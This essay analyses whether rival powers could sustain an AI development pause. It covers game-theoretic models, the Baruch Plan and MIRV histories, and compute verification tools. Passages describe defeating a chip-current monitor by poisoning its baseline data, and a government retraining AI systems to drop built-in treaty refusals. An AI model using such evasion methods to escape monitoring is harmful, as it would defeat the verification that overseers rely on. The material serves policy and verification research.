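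Large populations of AI agents could create far more competitors than there are states. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how unguided competition might keep producing complex, intelligent forms of organisation while gradually eliminating every kind of being we care about. Whatever acquires resources and copies itself fastest becomes more common, whether or not it has any other quality worth keeping. Bostrom (2009) observes that human reproductive instincts and child-rearing preferences don't maximise fitness, and that evolution takes many generations to reshape behaviour. By contrast, people can copy software as fast as they can supply hardware to run it, so selection among AI agents could take years rather than millennia.

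This could quickly undermine a partial agreement. Suppose the owners of half of all agents agree to limit their agents' growth to tenfold a year, while everyone else's agents multiply 25-fold a year, the rate in Forethought's 2025 paper. After three years, the owners who accepted the limit would have about 6 percent of all agents, which would give them a strong reason to abandon the limit.

Bostrom argues that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits bring success. That would take a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. *What is a singleton?* (Bostrom 2006) says that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but could solve some coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. If so, the powers that could create one would have to act while there were still few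 enough of them to agree. The danger is that a single world authority might be very hard to replace. Forethought's 2026 essay favors a future with at least two major powers, partly because an autocrat who controlled everything could impose narrow values and leave nobody a way out.

The bleak outcome isn't certain either. *The Future of Human Evolution* doesn't predict it, but argues that we shouldn't be confident of a benign course. Forethought's 2025 paper raises the concern that countries willing to cut corners on safety or ethics will pull ahead and pressure others to lower their standards. It also suggests that people might hand one task after another to more competent AI systems until they had little influence left. But the paper notes that competition has driven a great deal of progress in the past, and says users in an open market are likely to favour honest and reliable AI models.

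Having many agents does not necessarily mean having many parties to a treaty. A billion agents running on chips in two countries are still subject to two governments, as long as those governments can control the agents' owners. The window closes when governments lose that control. The 2025 paper lists some of the questions this depends on, including who is liable for the harm an agent causes, whether anyone can trace its actions to a user, and whether a country must hand over a rogue agent that crosses its border. Political rights matter too, because giving each copy of an AI system one vote would give most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. Governments that settled these questions early could keep the number of parties small without creating a world authority.

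A small group of powers might also bind the rest by putting any that stay outside at a disadvantage. Finus and Pintassilgo note that cooperation is much easier when a coalition's growth harms outsiders rather than helping them. A coalition that controlled access to advanced chips could have that effect for as long as it kept control.

### Was the chance of 1946 ever real?

The attempt to put atomic energy under international control after the Second World War is an obvious candidate for a lost window. In early 1946 the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes an American proposal from that March, the Acheson-Lilienthal Plan, under which a United Nations authority would control all fissionable raw materials and every atomic activity with military uses. The United States would hand over its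 bombs and facilities in phases. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version that removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and required a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, before the United States had given up much.

The plan's design solved part of the verification problem. Baruch reasoned that inspectors would not have to work out what a national enrichment plant was for, because having one would break the rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The Soviet counter-proposal would have banned atomic weapons, required their destruction within three months and kept the veto. At the end of December, ten members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1959 there were more than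 10,000 nuclear warheads.

Yet an agreement was probably never possible in 1946. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his archive, says that he approved a proposal for international inspection in November 1946. But it says it is doubtful that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable, and that he wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet proposal, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

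American support was weak too. According to a history published by OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy, the United States refused to give up its deterrent without adequate controls because it was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe add that many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. They also doubt that any inspection scheme could have reassured the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival, since inspections might reveal targets for a preventive attack. They conclude that the failure had more than enough causes and that better policymaking alone would probably not have prevented it.

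The episode partly fits the bargaining model. The leader had a reason to hold out, and the two sides disagreed about how long its lead would last. But it doesn't test a deal made behind a veil of ignorance, because by 1946 everyone knew who had the bomb. The physicist Niels Bohr had come closer to proposing such a deal in 1944, when he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on international control. Stalin's later conduct suggests that talks would have been difficult even then, but it is weaker evidence about 1944 because his crash programme began only after Hiroshima.

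Anyone estimating h from history should therefore be careful about counting 1946 as a window that closed through delay. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that it is a single case, that one large shock might have changed it, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

Later events also weaken the claim that a missed window can never reopen. The SALT and START treaties limited the US and Soviet arsenals and used satellites and on-site inspections to check compliance. By then the two countries were much closer to parity, which Zaidi and Dafoe list among the conditions that might have made a bargain possible in 1946. These treaties were far less ambitious than the Baruch Plan, however, and came only after a long and dangerous arms race.

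Countries that fall behind in AI may never catch up. A country gains little more from nuclear weapons once it can reliably strike back after an attack, so the Soviet Union could catch up strategically. But Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of AI levels off. Forethought's 2025 paper warns that a temporary lead can also become permanent if the leader uses it to seize resources. For example, Russia expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and it still owes much of its power to that land. A country that used an AI lead to claim most of the resources in space might never face an equal again, and its rivals would have little to offer in a later negotiation.

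## Windows that close as secret cheating gets faster

Two powers could lose the chance of a lasting agreement even if the gap between them stayed the same and no new competitors appeared. If neither can check the other perfectly, each must be able to react in time when the other cheats. A party's *response window* is the time it has to answer a rival's secret breach before the breach becomes decisive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause on AI research in which this window shrinks every month, even while both sides keep their word.

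### Why a pause gets easier to break

In the model, a leader and a follower six months behind it both stop making their AI more capable. By then the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If the follower cheats, it can catch up by doing its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but it fades as the gap narrows because there is less left to learn.

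This is why closing a six-month gap takes longer than six months. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped is:

catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the initial ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. For example, if u is 4 and δ is 13.4 percent, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. Gan took the six-month and 12-month targets from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are judgments rather than measurements.

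During the pause, both countries go on installing chips. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so after a year a secret programme could do research twice as fast as on the first day. A follower that cheated at the start would catch the leader in 12 months. If it first complied for a year, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74, although the visible gap between the two countries would be the same throughout.

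A response that is fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. If inspectors take ten months to discover a breach, the leader has two months to spare at the start of the pause. A year later, the follower would already be ahead by the time inspectors discovered the breach.

### What it takes to deter a breach

Gan next asks whether the two governments would choose to comply. Each faces the same four payoffs:

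| Outcome for a country | Symbol | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | C | 2.5 |
| It breaks the pause and its rival doesn't respond in time | T | 3.2 |
| Both race | R | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | S | 0.6 |

In the assumed payoffs, survival is worth 1 and full strategic control another 4, which the two countries share equally if both pause or both advance. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breach is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

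Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Advancing yields 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other country pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if it advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

Monitoring makes a breach riskier. Suppose inspectors uncover a continuing breach at an average rate of m findings per month. Their chance of doing so within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If they succeed, the other country restarts its programme and the cheater gets only the racing payoff. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when:

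e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

With Gan's numbers, a breach can have at most a 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent, chance of success. Solving for m gives the deterrence bound:

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] = 0.383

The symbol ξ measures how tempting a breach is. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires inspectors to find a breach in 31 months on average, a rate of 0.0319 findings per month.

The threat to restart must also be credible. It is credible here because a government that discovers a breach gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait. If racing were dangerous enough, waiting would be the better choice and the threat would not deter cheating.

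### What the two sides will pay

Monitoring costs each country η for each unit of m, and Gan sets η at 27. No country will spend more on monitoring than it gains by pausing instead of racing. This gives the participation bound:

m ≤ (C − R) / η = 1.5/27 = 0.0556

Both governments can accept the pause and keep it only if the deterrence bound doesn't exceed the participation bound:

ξ / w ≤ (C − R) / η

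If the countries differ, the country that is harder to deter sets the left side, and the country less willing to pay sets the right side. In the baseline, the window must be at least 6.89 months long, and it falls below that at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Window for answering the follower (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
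| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would gain less from the pause than the 1.0 it gets from racing, so neither would agree to pause.

The date depends a good deal on the cost of monitoring. Halving the cost keeps cooperation supportable through month 31.8. After that, the game no longer applies, because the planned 36-month pause would end and the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. Doubling the cost rules out the pause from the beginning, because the countries would need a window of almost 14 months and have only 12. The date also falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart after discovering a breach, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

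The two countries can also make cooperation last longer by agreeing to do the same amount of safety research and to verify it. In Gan's simulation, this lowers the risk of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent during and after a 36-month pause. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10 percent risk raises the value of pausing from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work adds more than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

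### Imperfect checks can be enough

A cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it, so inspectors need only about a 32 percent chance of detecting a breach in time to make cheating a bad bet. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to sign early, because even fairly weak verification can be enough.

But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The two countries also could not buy much more protection. At the start of the pause, the most monitoring both would pay for gives a 49 percent chance of detecting cheating in time. Raising that chance to 90 percent would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause.

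Deterrence also depends on correctly judging how much a rival values a successful breach. If one side valued it at 4.0 instead of 3.2, inspectors would need a 50 percent chance of catching a breach in time, the required window would be about 12.5 months, and no pause could start at the baseline cost. A government that regards a single successful breach as intolerable therefore has reason to demand better verification than the deterrence bound requires, even if it thinks its rival will probably comply.

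### How long a pause holds and when to sign it

In Gan's model, time runs from the start of the pause. The model limits how long a pause can hold, but it does not include the choice between signing this year and signing next year. In the two-date model, that limit most directly affects f, the risk of an early collapse.

Starting a pause later can even be better. Suppose monitoring that costs half as much will become available in 24 months. A pause that began today would lose support about five months before then, while one that began a year from now would keep its support for almost seven months after. The later start is better only if the parties can still agree by then and the intervening year of progress isn't too dangerous.

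Waiting doesn't necessarily shorten the response window at the start of the pause. In a version of Gan's model without diffusion, that window depends on how many months behind the follower is and how its research capacity compares with the leader's. Two rivals could race for another year without changing either. But the chance to agree shrinks if the follower catches up in the meantime. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, would need only 4.4 months to draw level. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and a pause couldn't start at the baseline cost, though it could at half that cost.

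When two countries have equal capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so whether cooperation is supportable depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a country would make in the first 12 months at full speed, cooperation is supportable until month 12.4. If six months' progress is enough, cooperation is never supportable. In the earlier bargaining result, evenly matched powers had the most to gain from a deal. They may find it easiest to agree on terms, but they may also have the most trouble enforcing them.

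Delay can also close the window more directly. *AI breakout time* (2026), a forum post, measures the time a well-resourced team would need to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. It takes the idea from the Iran nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year from a bomb. Because AI helps researchers build its successors, every advance before a pause may shorten this time. The post recommends a margin of two to three years, since an estimate of three years might turn out to be one. Its author thought in September 2026 that AI capable of fully improving itself was only one to two years away, and suggested destroying the most capable existing models to restore the margin.

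That forecast is one person's view, but the distinction affects whether two governments can wait. They can if they mainly fear each other and neither gets much better at breaking out, but if they mainly fear the technology, waiting reduces their margin even when the gap between them doesn't change.

### Could better tools arrive in time?

Two powers might sign with today's tools and hope that better ones will extend the pause. In Gan's example, cutting the cost of monitoring by about 17 percent would keep cooperation supportable to month 24, and a cut of about 39 percent would extend that to month 31.8. But the tools would have to be working by month 18.9, and it is uncertain whether they will be ready by then.

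The time a secret programme needs to catch up halves in roughly the first two years and then keeps falling towards zero. An indefinite pause would therefore need monitoring to keep getting cheaper or the response to keep getting faster. Governments could respond faster by keeping their own programmes ready to restart, but a programme that can restart quickly for defence could presumably also be used to cheat quickly.

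They could also stop adding chips. Gan finds that the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring affect the date more than the other inputs tested. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the baseline date would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9. AI Futures Project calls computing power that accumulates unused during an agreement "dry tinder", because it could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. This is a particular problem for long pauses, such as the five-year pause in its Plan A.

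*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that, like the draft by Scher and colleagues, combines chip controls with limits on research. Chip controls would address the cause of the shrinking window in Gan's model, but they might not stop the shrinking entirely, because better algorithms could let a secret programme do more with the same chips. *AI breakout time* proposes lowering the permitted level of AI if an efficiency gain leaks. The parties would therefore have to let the overseeing authority tighten the limits after signing.

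### How much weight the dates can bear

Month 18.9 comes from an example, and governments shouldn't plan a treaty around it. Gan says that the values placed on survival and control aren't based on evidence, and the dates are sensitive to them. If the leader could expect 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from pausing, and the date would fall to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it would fall to month 2.9.

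The model also assumes that the window for responding to a breach by the leader stays at 12 months. If growing computing power shortens that window too, and 12 months of full-speed progress would make the leader's breach decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

Another assumption is that being overtaken is itself a strategic defeat. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that keeps waiting. But the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6, because its research runs more than seven times as fast as the follower's at the same capability and date. How soon the follower overtakes matters if a country could use a temporary lead before then, perhaps to coerce its rival. The follower's cheating isn't decisive in this example if all that matters is who reaches the most advanced level first.

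The assumed risks can change the result even more. The chance of catastrophe in a race is 40 percent in the game but 80 percent in the simulation. With the simulation's risks, a leader that discovered a breach at the start would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause eventually makes racing less dangerous, which makes the leader's threat to race credible. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Gan describes month 6.1 as an opening date for an agreement, but it is hard to see how the parties would get there, since the safety research happens during a pause that the model can't yet support. If a race carries a 28 percent risk instead, the threat is credible immediately, but the pause is worth so much less that it lasts only to month 0.1.

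Even when both bounds allow cooperation, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. Two governments could satisfy every condition in the model and still fail to keep a pause, because each will cheat if it expects the other to.

The model leaves out false alarms, repeated renewals and the secrets inspectors might learn. Renewals could make cooperation easier, while false alarms could make it harder. The model's finding that windows shrink over time seems more reliable than its dates. For every degree of similarity between the rivals that Gan tried, any window that existed at the start was shorter after two years. Doubling the length of a full-speed takeoff from 18 to 36 months moves the baseline date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

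### The missiles that satellites couldn't tell apart

In Gan's model, cheating gets faster but not harder to see. During the Cold War, cheating became harder for both sides to see with the arrival of MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile carry several warheads to different targets. The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968.

In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Kieninger (2016) explains why a ban on MIRVs had to come early. Satellites and radar could probably monitor a halt to flight tests. After deployment, however, nobody could distinguish a missile with MIRVs from an ordinary one without inspecting it, and the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections. The two sides could limit MIRVs only if they agreed before either had tested enough to have a working weapon.

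American military leaders opposed a halt, but they saw much the same difference between tests and deployed missiles. In *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, Wheeler (1969) wrote that the United States could detect full-range Soviet tests that followed familiar procedures, though he was less confident about other methods. He saw little prospect of finding out how many deployed missiles carried MIRVs. He also warned, less than a year after the first test, that the Soviets would view a proposed halt with great suspicion if they thought American tests had already proved the technology.

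Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted to stop both MIRVs and missile defences. President Nixon forbade him to offer this to the Soviets at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). In April 1970 the United States proposed banning the testing and deployment of MIRVs, but not their production, and demanded on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment, but not testing, and refused inspections. The American offer would have stopped the Soviets from running the tests they still needed, while the Soviet offer would have let them catch up. According to Kieninger, the White House designed its proposal to be unacceptable.

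A US advisory committee suggested a compromise in which Washington would add a flight-test ban to the Soviet proposal, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. The committee believed the United States could monitor such a ban adequately. The governments didn't adopt the idea. The SALT I agreements, signed on 26 May 1972, limited missile launchers but left MIRVs unrestricted. They relied on each side's own technical means of verification, with no access to the other's territory (Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes the terms). The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles.

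The episode is good evidence that the stage when a weapon is easy to check can end while negotiators argue, but weaker evidence that slow verification tools kept the two sides from reaching a treaty. Nixon wanted MIRVs to preserve an American advantage, and nobody knows whether the Soviets would have accepted Smith's plan. The chance may also not have been gone for good. Potter (1977) called it a myth that the time for an effective and verifiable MIRV ban had passed, and the later START treaties used on-site inspections.

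A large training run may be the closest AI equivalent of a flight test, because it occupies many chips for a long time. Once a developer has finished a model, it can copy the model and run it on far fewer chips. A power that completed an important training run just before proposing a pause could expect the suspicion that Wheeler predicted.

Watching researchers may become less useful too. Scher and colleagues think probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, and this small number makes limits on the research easier for inspectors to check. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts that AI will automate much of this work. A government could then continue forbidden research with far fewer of the people inspectors know to watch.

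## What better coordination tools would do, and when they could be ready

Two powers that wait for better coordination tools are counting on several technologies at different stages of development. Some are only ideas, some are prototypes, and some already work in commercial settings where nobody is trying very hard to cheat. An AI treaty needs tools that produce evidence rival governments will accept about each other, and a product can be on sale for years without meeting that standard.

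### A tool for each job

Today's AI comes closest to helping parties find terms. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes automated negotiation, in which each party tells an AI delegate what it wants and the delegates bargain through a neutral mediator. The mediator receives private information from both sides without passing it on, and looks for deals that both would like. Negotiators who now hide how little they would accept could often reveal it safely to the mediator. But Forethought concedes that parties will sometimes gain by lying to the mediator, because impossibility theorems show that no mediator can remove this incentive without giving up many good deals.

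People can already experiment with AI delegates in low-stakes talks. High-stakes talks would need better security than is possible today, and developers don't yet know how to make a delegate serve the real interests of whoever it represents instead of just pleasing them. AI facilitation tools are further along. They interview the members of a group, map their disagreements and propose statements that most could accept. The Habermas Machine, a 2024 system, did a version of this, and participants found it useful. Such a tool might help a government's ministries agree on a position before talks begin.

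An AI arbitrator could settle disputes. It would confirm its reading of the agreement with the parties in advance, collect evidence from each over private channels, and explain its ruling. The losing side could appeal. Language models can do basic versions of these steps, but they are poor at weighing conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world, and nobody can yet show that they are neutral enough for high-stakes cases. Both problems would matter in a dispute over what a facility's chips are doing. The ruling would still need to be enforced by other means, but a quick and credible one might stop a misunderstanding from ending the agreement.

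Confidential monitoring checks compliance. One party opens its records to an AI auditor, which requests anything that seems to be missing and reports only on the questions both parties agreed on. The operator then deletes the auditor's copy of the records. Forethought lists six tools roughly from most to least achievable with present technology, and confidential monitoring comes last. It may also be the tool an AI treaty needs most, since each power wants to know what happens inside the other's most secret facilities.

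Hardware can do some of the checking too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, that can read everything going in or out. The processor can encrypt and authenticate records of what the AI chip did, so an inspector could confirm, without seeing the work itself, that the chip's owner followed the rules. It could also enforce rules by restricting what the AI chip does. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks outside the chip and checks that rely on personnel.

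An unusual enforcement tool is AI-enabled self-commitment, in which a government relies on AI systems that won't help it break its word. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest training AI systems to refuse to violate international agreements. If AI does most of a country's research, such refusals would make a secret breach much harder. They think a few years of research could probably produce such refusals in 2024's systems, but that doing so may be extremely difficult with much more capable ones. Self-commitment also depends on verification, because a rival would need to check that the government hadn't retrained its systems to drop the refusal.

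### Tools that also help conspirators

The same tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise or a small group plot a coup. The confidential versions are the most worrying, because the privacy that lets two governments share military information would also protect conspirators. Forethought therefore calls general acceleration of these tools "somewhat fraught" and favours only "defense-favoured" versions, chosen carefully by designers with possible abuses in mind. It still expects speeding up some versions to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them to coordinate against abusers. But it isn't confident about which versions are best.

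It may be hard to separate good uses of these tools from bad ones. A pact among AI companies to slow down for safety would use much the same tools as a pact to keep prices high. Two leading powers could also use a confidential mediator to reach a deal at the expense of every other country. Wide access and open designs would reduce these dangers, but governments may resist both on matters of their own security.

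### How long verification would take

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart graded the feasibility of dozens of mechanisms and estimated how long each would take to design and put in place. A "high" grade means they knew of no major technological hurdle. A "medium" grade means the mechanism needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably complete in a year.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time needed |
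|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite imagery of data centres | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips that show signs of tampering | High | 1–5 years |
| Locating chips by signal delay | High | 2–4 years |
| Secure areas on chips that run only approved code | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Flexible hardware guarantees | Medium | 2–5 years |

These estimates assume political will comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the grades. The estimates also count from the start of a serious effort, so five years of half-hearted work after 2024 would not meet the table's estimates in 2029.

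A government that needs to act quickly can often rely on inspections instead of waiting for new technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, but their hosts would have to let them in.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares what states could verify immediately with what they could verify after five years of serious effort. States could already verify an agreement to pool resources. They couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but five years of work would probably change that. The grade rises only from "no" to "maybe" for a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies, and from "very limited" to "limited" for limits on AI-enabled weapons. The optimism about data centres is fairly robust, because the report already assumes that developers can spread training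 across many small sites and that algorithms may improve quickly, both of which would make verification harder.

The wait depends heavily on whether the checking equipment is built into AI chips or placed outside them. New chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power, and inspectors can't examine the whole structure of a finished chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy equipment outside the chip within several months of focused effort, though they say the cost and difficulty of doing this at scale are still unclear.

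Ansari (2026) is more pessimistic about hardware. His April review, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 mechanisms on a scale from currently deployable to speculative. Physical inspections, export controls and rough monitoring of electricity use were deployable. Meters that count a chip's operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and built-in off-switches still needed research, although a treaty would need them most. For on-chip meters, he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme begun in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and early 2034.

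The gap between "several months" and eight years is mostly because some tools need only new equipment in existing data centres, while others need new chips. Retrofitting existing chips narrows the gap. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the flexible guarantees in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The AI Futures Project's Plan A allows a similar period, one to two years, for verification research.

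### A design and a prototype from 2026

Work published in 2026 gives some support to the faster route. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) specifies a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The device computes hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data changes but don't reveal it, for everything that passes through. An inspector can later pick some hashes and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it against the declared work. If 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

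A passive optical splitter copies the light in the cable, so the operator can watch everything the inspector receives, and the two sides don't need a processor that both trust. Somebody must still search the building for hidden connections. The device also doesn't make secret work harder to do, only harder to get the results out. It is still a specification, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

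In a laboratory test reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre AI chip, and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A statistical model trained only on permitted work flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second samples of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

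This is impressive for such a simple sensor, but far from enough to monitor a rival state. The model on the chip had 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the test didn't include an operator who adjusted his disguises to beat the detector. An operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold. Adding 18 samples of training, about 90 seconds' worth, to the 340 samples in those recordings made one kind of hidden training completely invisible to the monitor, which gave no sign that anything was wrong. False alarms may also be a problem. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, which is too few to establish a rate, but if every chip in a cluster of 100,000 did the same, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour.

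The tools fall roughly into four stages:

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Idea or design | AI auditors for rival states; AI systems that refuse to break treaties; guarantee processors; fingerprinting of data-centre traffic |
| Prototype | The Habermas Machine; checking a chip's work from its electric current |
| In use for other purposes | Secure areas on single AI chips; cloud providers' billing records |
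| Accepted by rivals in nuclear treaties | Satellite monitoring; on-site inspections |

Moving up a stage can be slow even for a widely used product. NVIDIA's H100 chips already have secure areas, but Ansari notes that these don't yet protect work spread across several chips, and a frontier training run uses hundreds or thousands.

### What would make a rival trust the tools

A government will suspect any device that its rival designed or built. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers several remedies. Governments could vet an existing commercial design, which would be quick, but companies usually protect their devices against less determined attackers. They could design a new device together and make each side justify every choice, so that neither could easily hide a weakness in it. If they trusted each other too little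 for that, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

They would also have to watch production. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. This would have a 63 percent chance of exposing a cheat who had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into the supply. It would almost certainly miss someone who needed only one compromised device to smuggle out a single powerful model, so the parties would need other defences.

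Better tools also can't make a government want an agreement. Better inspection technology wouldn't have changed Nixon's aims in the MIRV talks, for example. Harack and colleagues say that without political will to build and install verification systems, AI computations will stay largely unverifiable. But better tools can help leaders reach a deal when they want one and don't trust each other. Harack and colleagues credit new ways of verifying missiles with widening the options for arms control late in the Cold War and helping to make the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible.

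### Does coordination get easier with time?

Several trends suggest that coordination will get harder. As computing gets cheaper, more groups can afford a dangerous project, so a pact to hold back needs more members. More impressive demonstrations of AI will draw in governments that now see it as an ordinary technology. People also tend to find it easier to give up a distant benefit than an imminent one, although they may discount distant dangers too.

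Other trends would help. If more officials come to believe that a reckless AI project could kill everyone, fewer will want to cheat on an agreement. Safety research could replace vague pleas for caution with a specific demand to wait until researchers solve a named problem. Better computer security would let a developer pause without fearing that someone would steal its work and continue it. Surveillance may improve, but so may the means of evading it.

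*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) helps explain why both views can be partly right. It examines which parts of verification would still work as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Inspectors could keep monitoring declared facilities, since they check each chip separately and can cut the power as a last resort. They could also keep tracking new chips as long as a handful of firms control production. But finding hidden chips would eventually become intractable.

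Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might leak information. According to figures Koopmanschap and Barten cite from the research group Epoch AI, the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and researchers could match only 15 percent of them to known facilities. They could trace most of the rest to an owner, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips had no known owner. Epoch looked only for large sites with public information, so a government with spies and inspectors would probably find more.

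Over time, it will therefore probably become easier to check what a declared chip is doing, but harder to be sure that a rival has declared all its chips. Every chip that leaves a factory unrecorded adds to this uncertainty. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties tracked all new chips, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. So although a government can reasonably wait for better sensors, it has much less reason to delay starting a register of chips.

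### A race between the tools and the window

Some simple arithmetic shows what faster AI does to the chance of getting the tools in time. Suppose that better tools arrive at a rate of m per year and the window closes at a rate of c per year. (This m has nothing to do with the monitoring rate in Gan's model.) If m is 0.3 and c is 0.15, the tools take 3.3 years to arrive on average, and the window lasts 6.7 years. If the two events are independent and their rates stay constant, the chance that the tools come first is:

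m / (m + c) = 0.3 / 0.45 = 2/3

Faster AI might double both rates. The chance would still be 0.6/0.9, or two thirds. Both events would simply happen sooner.

But a tool isn't usable on the day someone invents it. Factories have to produce it, technicians have to install it and rival governments have to satisfy themselves that it works. If this takes L years, the window must stay open for all of them, which has a probability of e^(−cL). The chance of having usable tools in time is then:

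[m / (m + c)] × e^(−cL)

| Adoption lag | m = 0.3, c = 0.15 | Both rates doubled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| Six months | 62% | 57% |
| One year | 57% | 49% |
| Four years | 37% | 20% |

With a fixed lag of one year, doubling the speed of everything else cuts the chance from 57 to 49 percent. Faster AI can therefore weaken the case for waiting even when it speeds up the tools as much as the dangers. To get back to 57 percent, the tools would have to arrive about 3.4 times as fast as at first. With a four-year lag, Ansari's figure for getting new chips into wide use, no speed of invention would be enough. Even if the tools existed today, a window closing at the doubled rate would have only a 30 percent chance of staying open until the rollout was finished.

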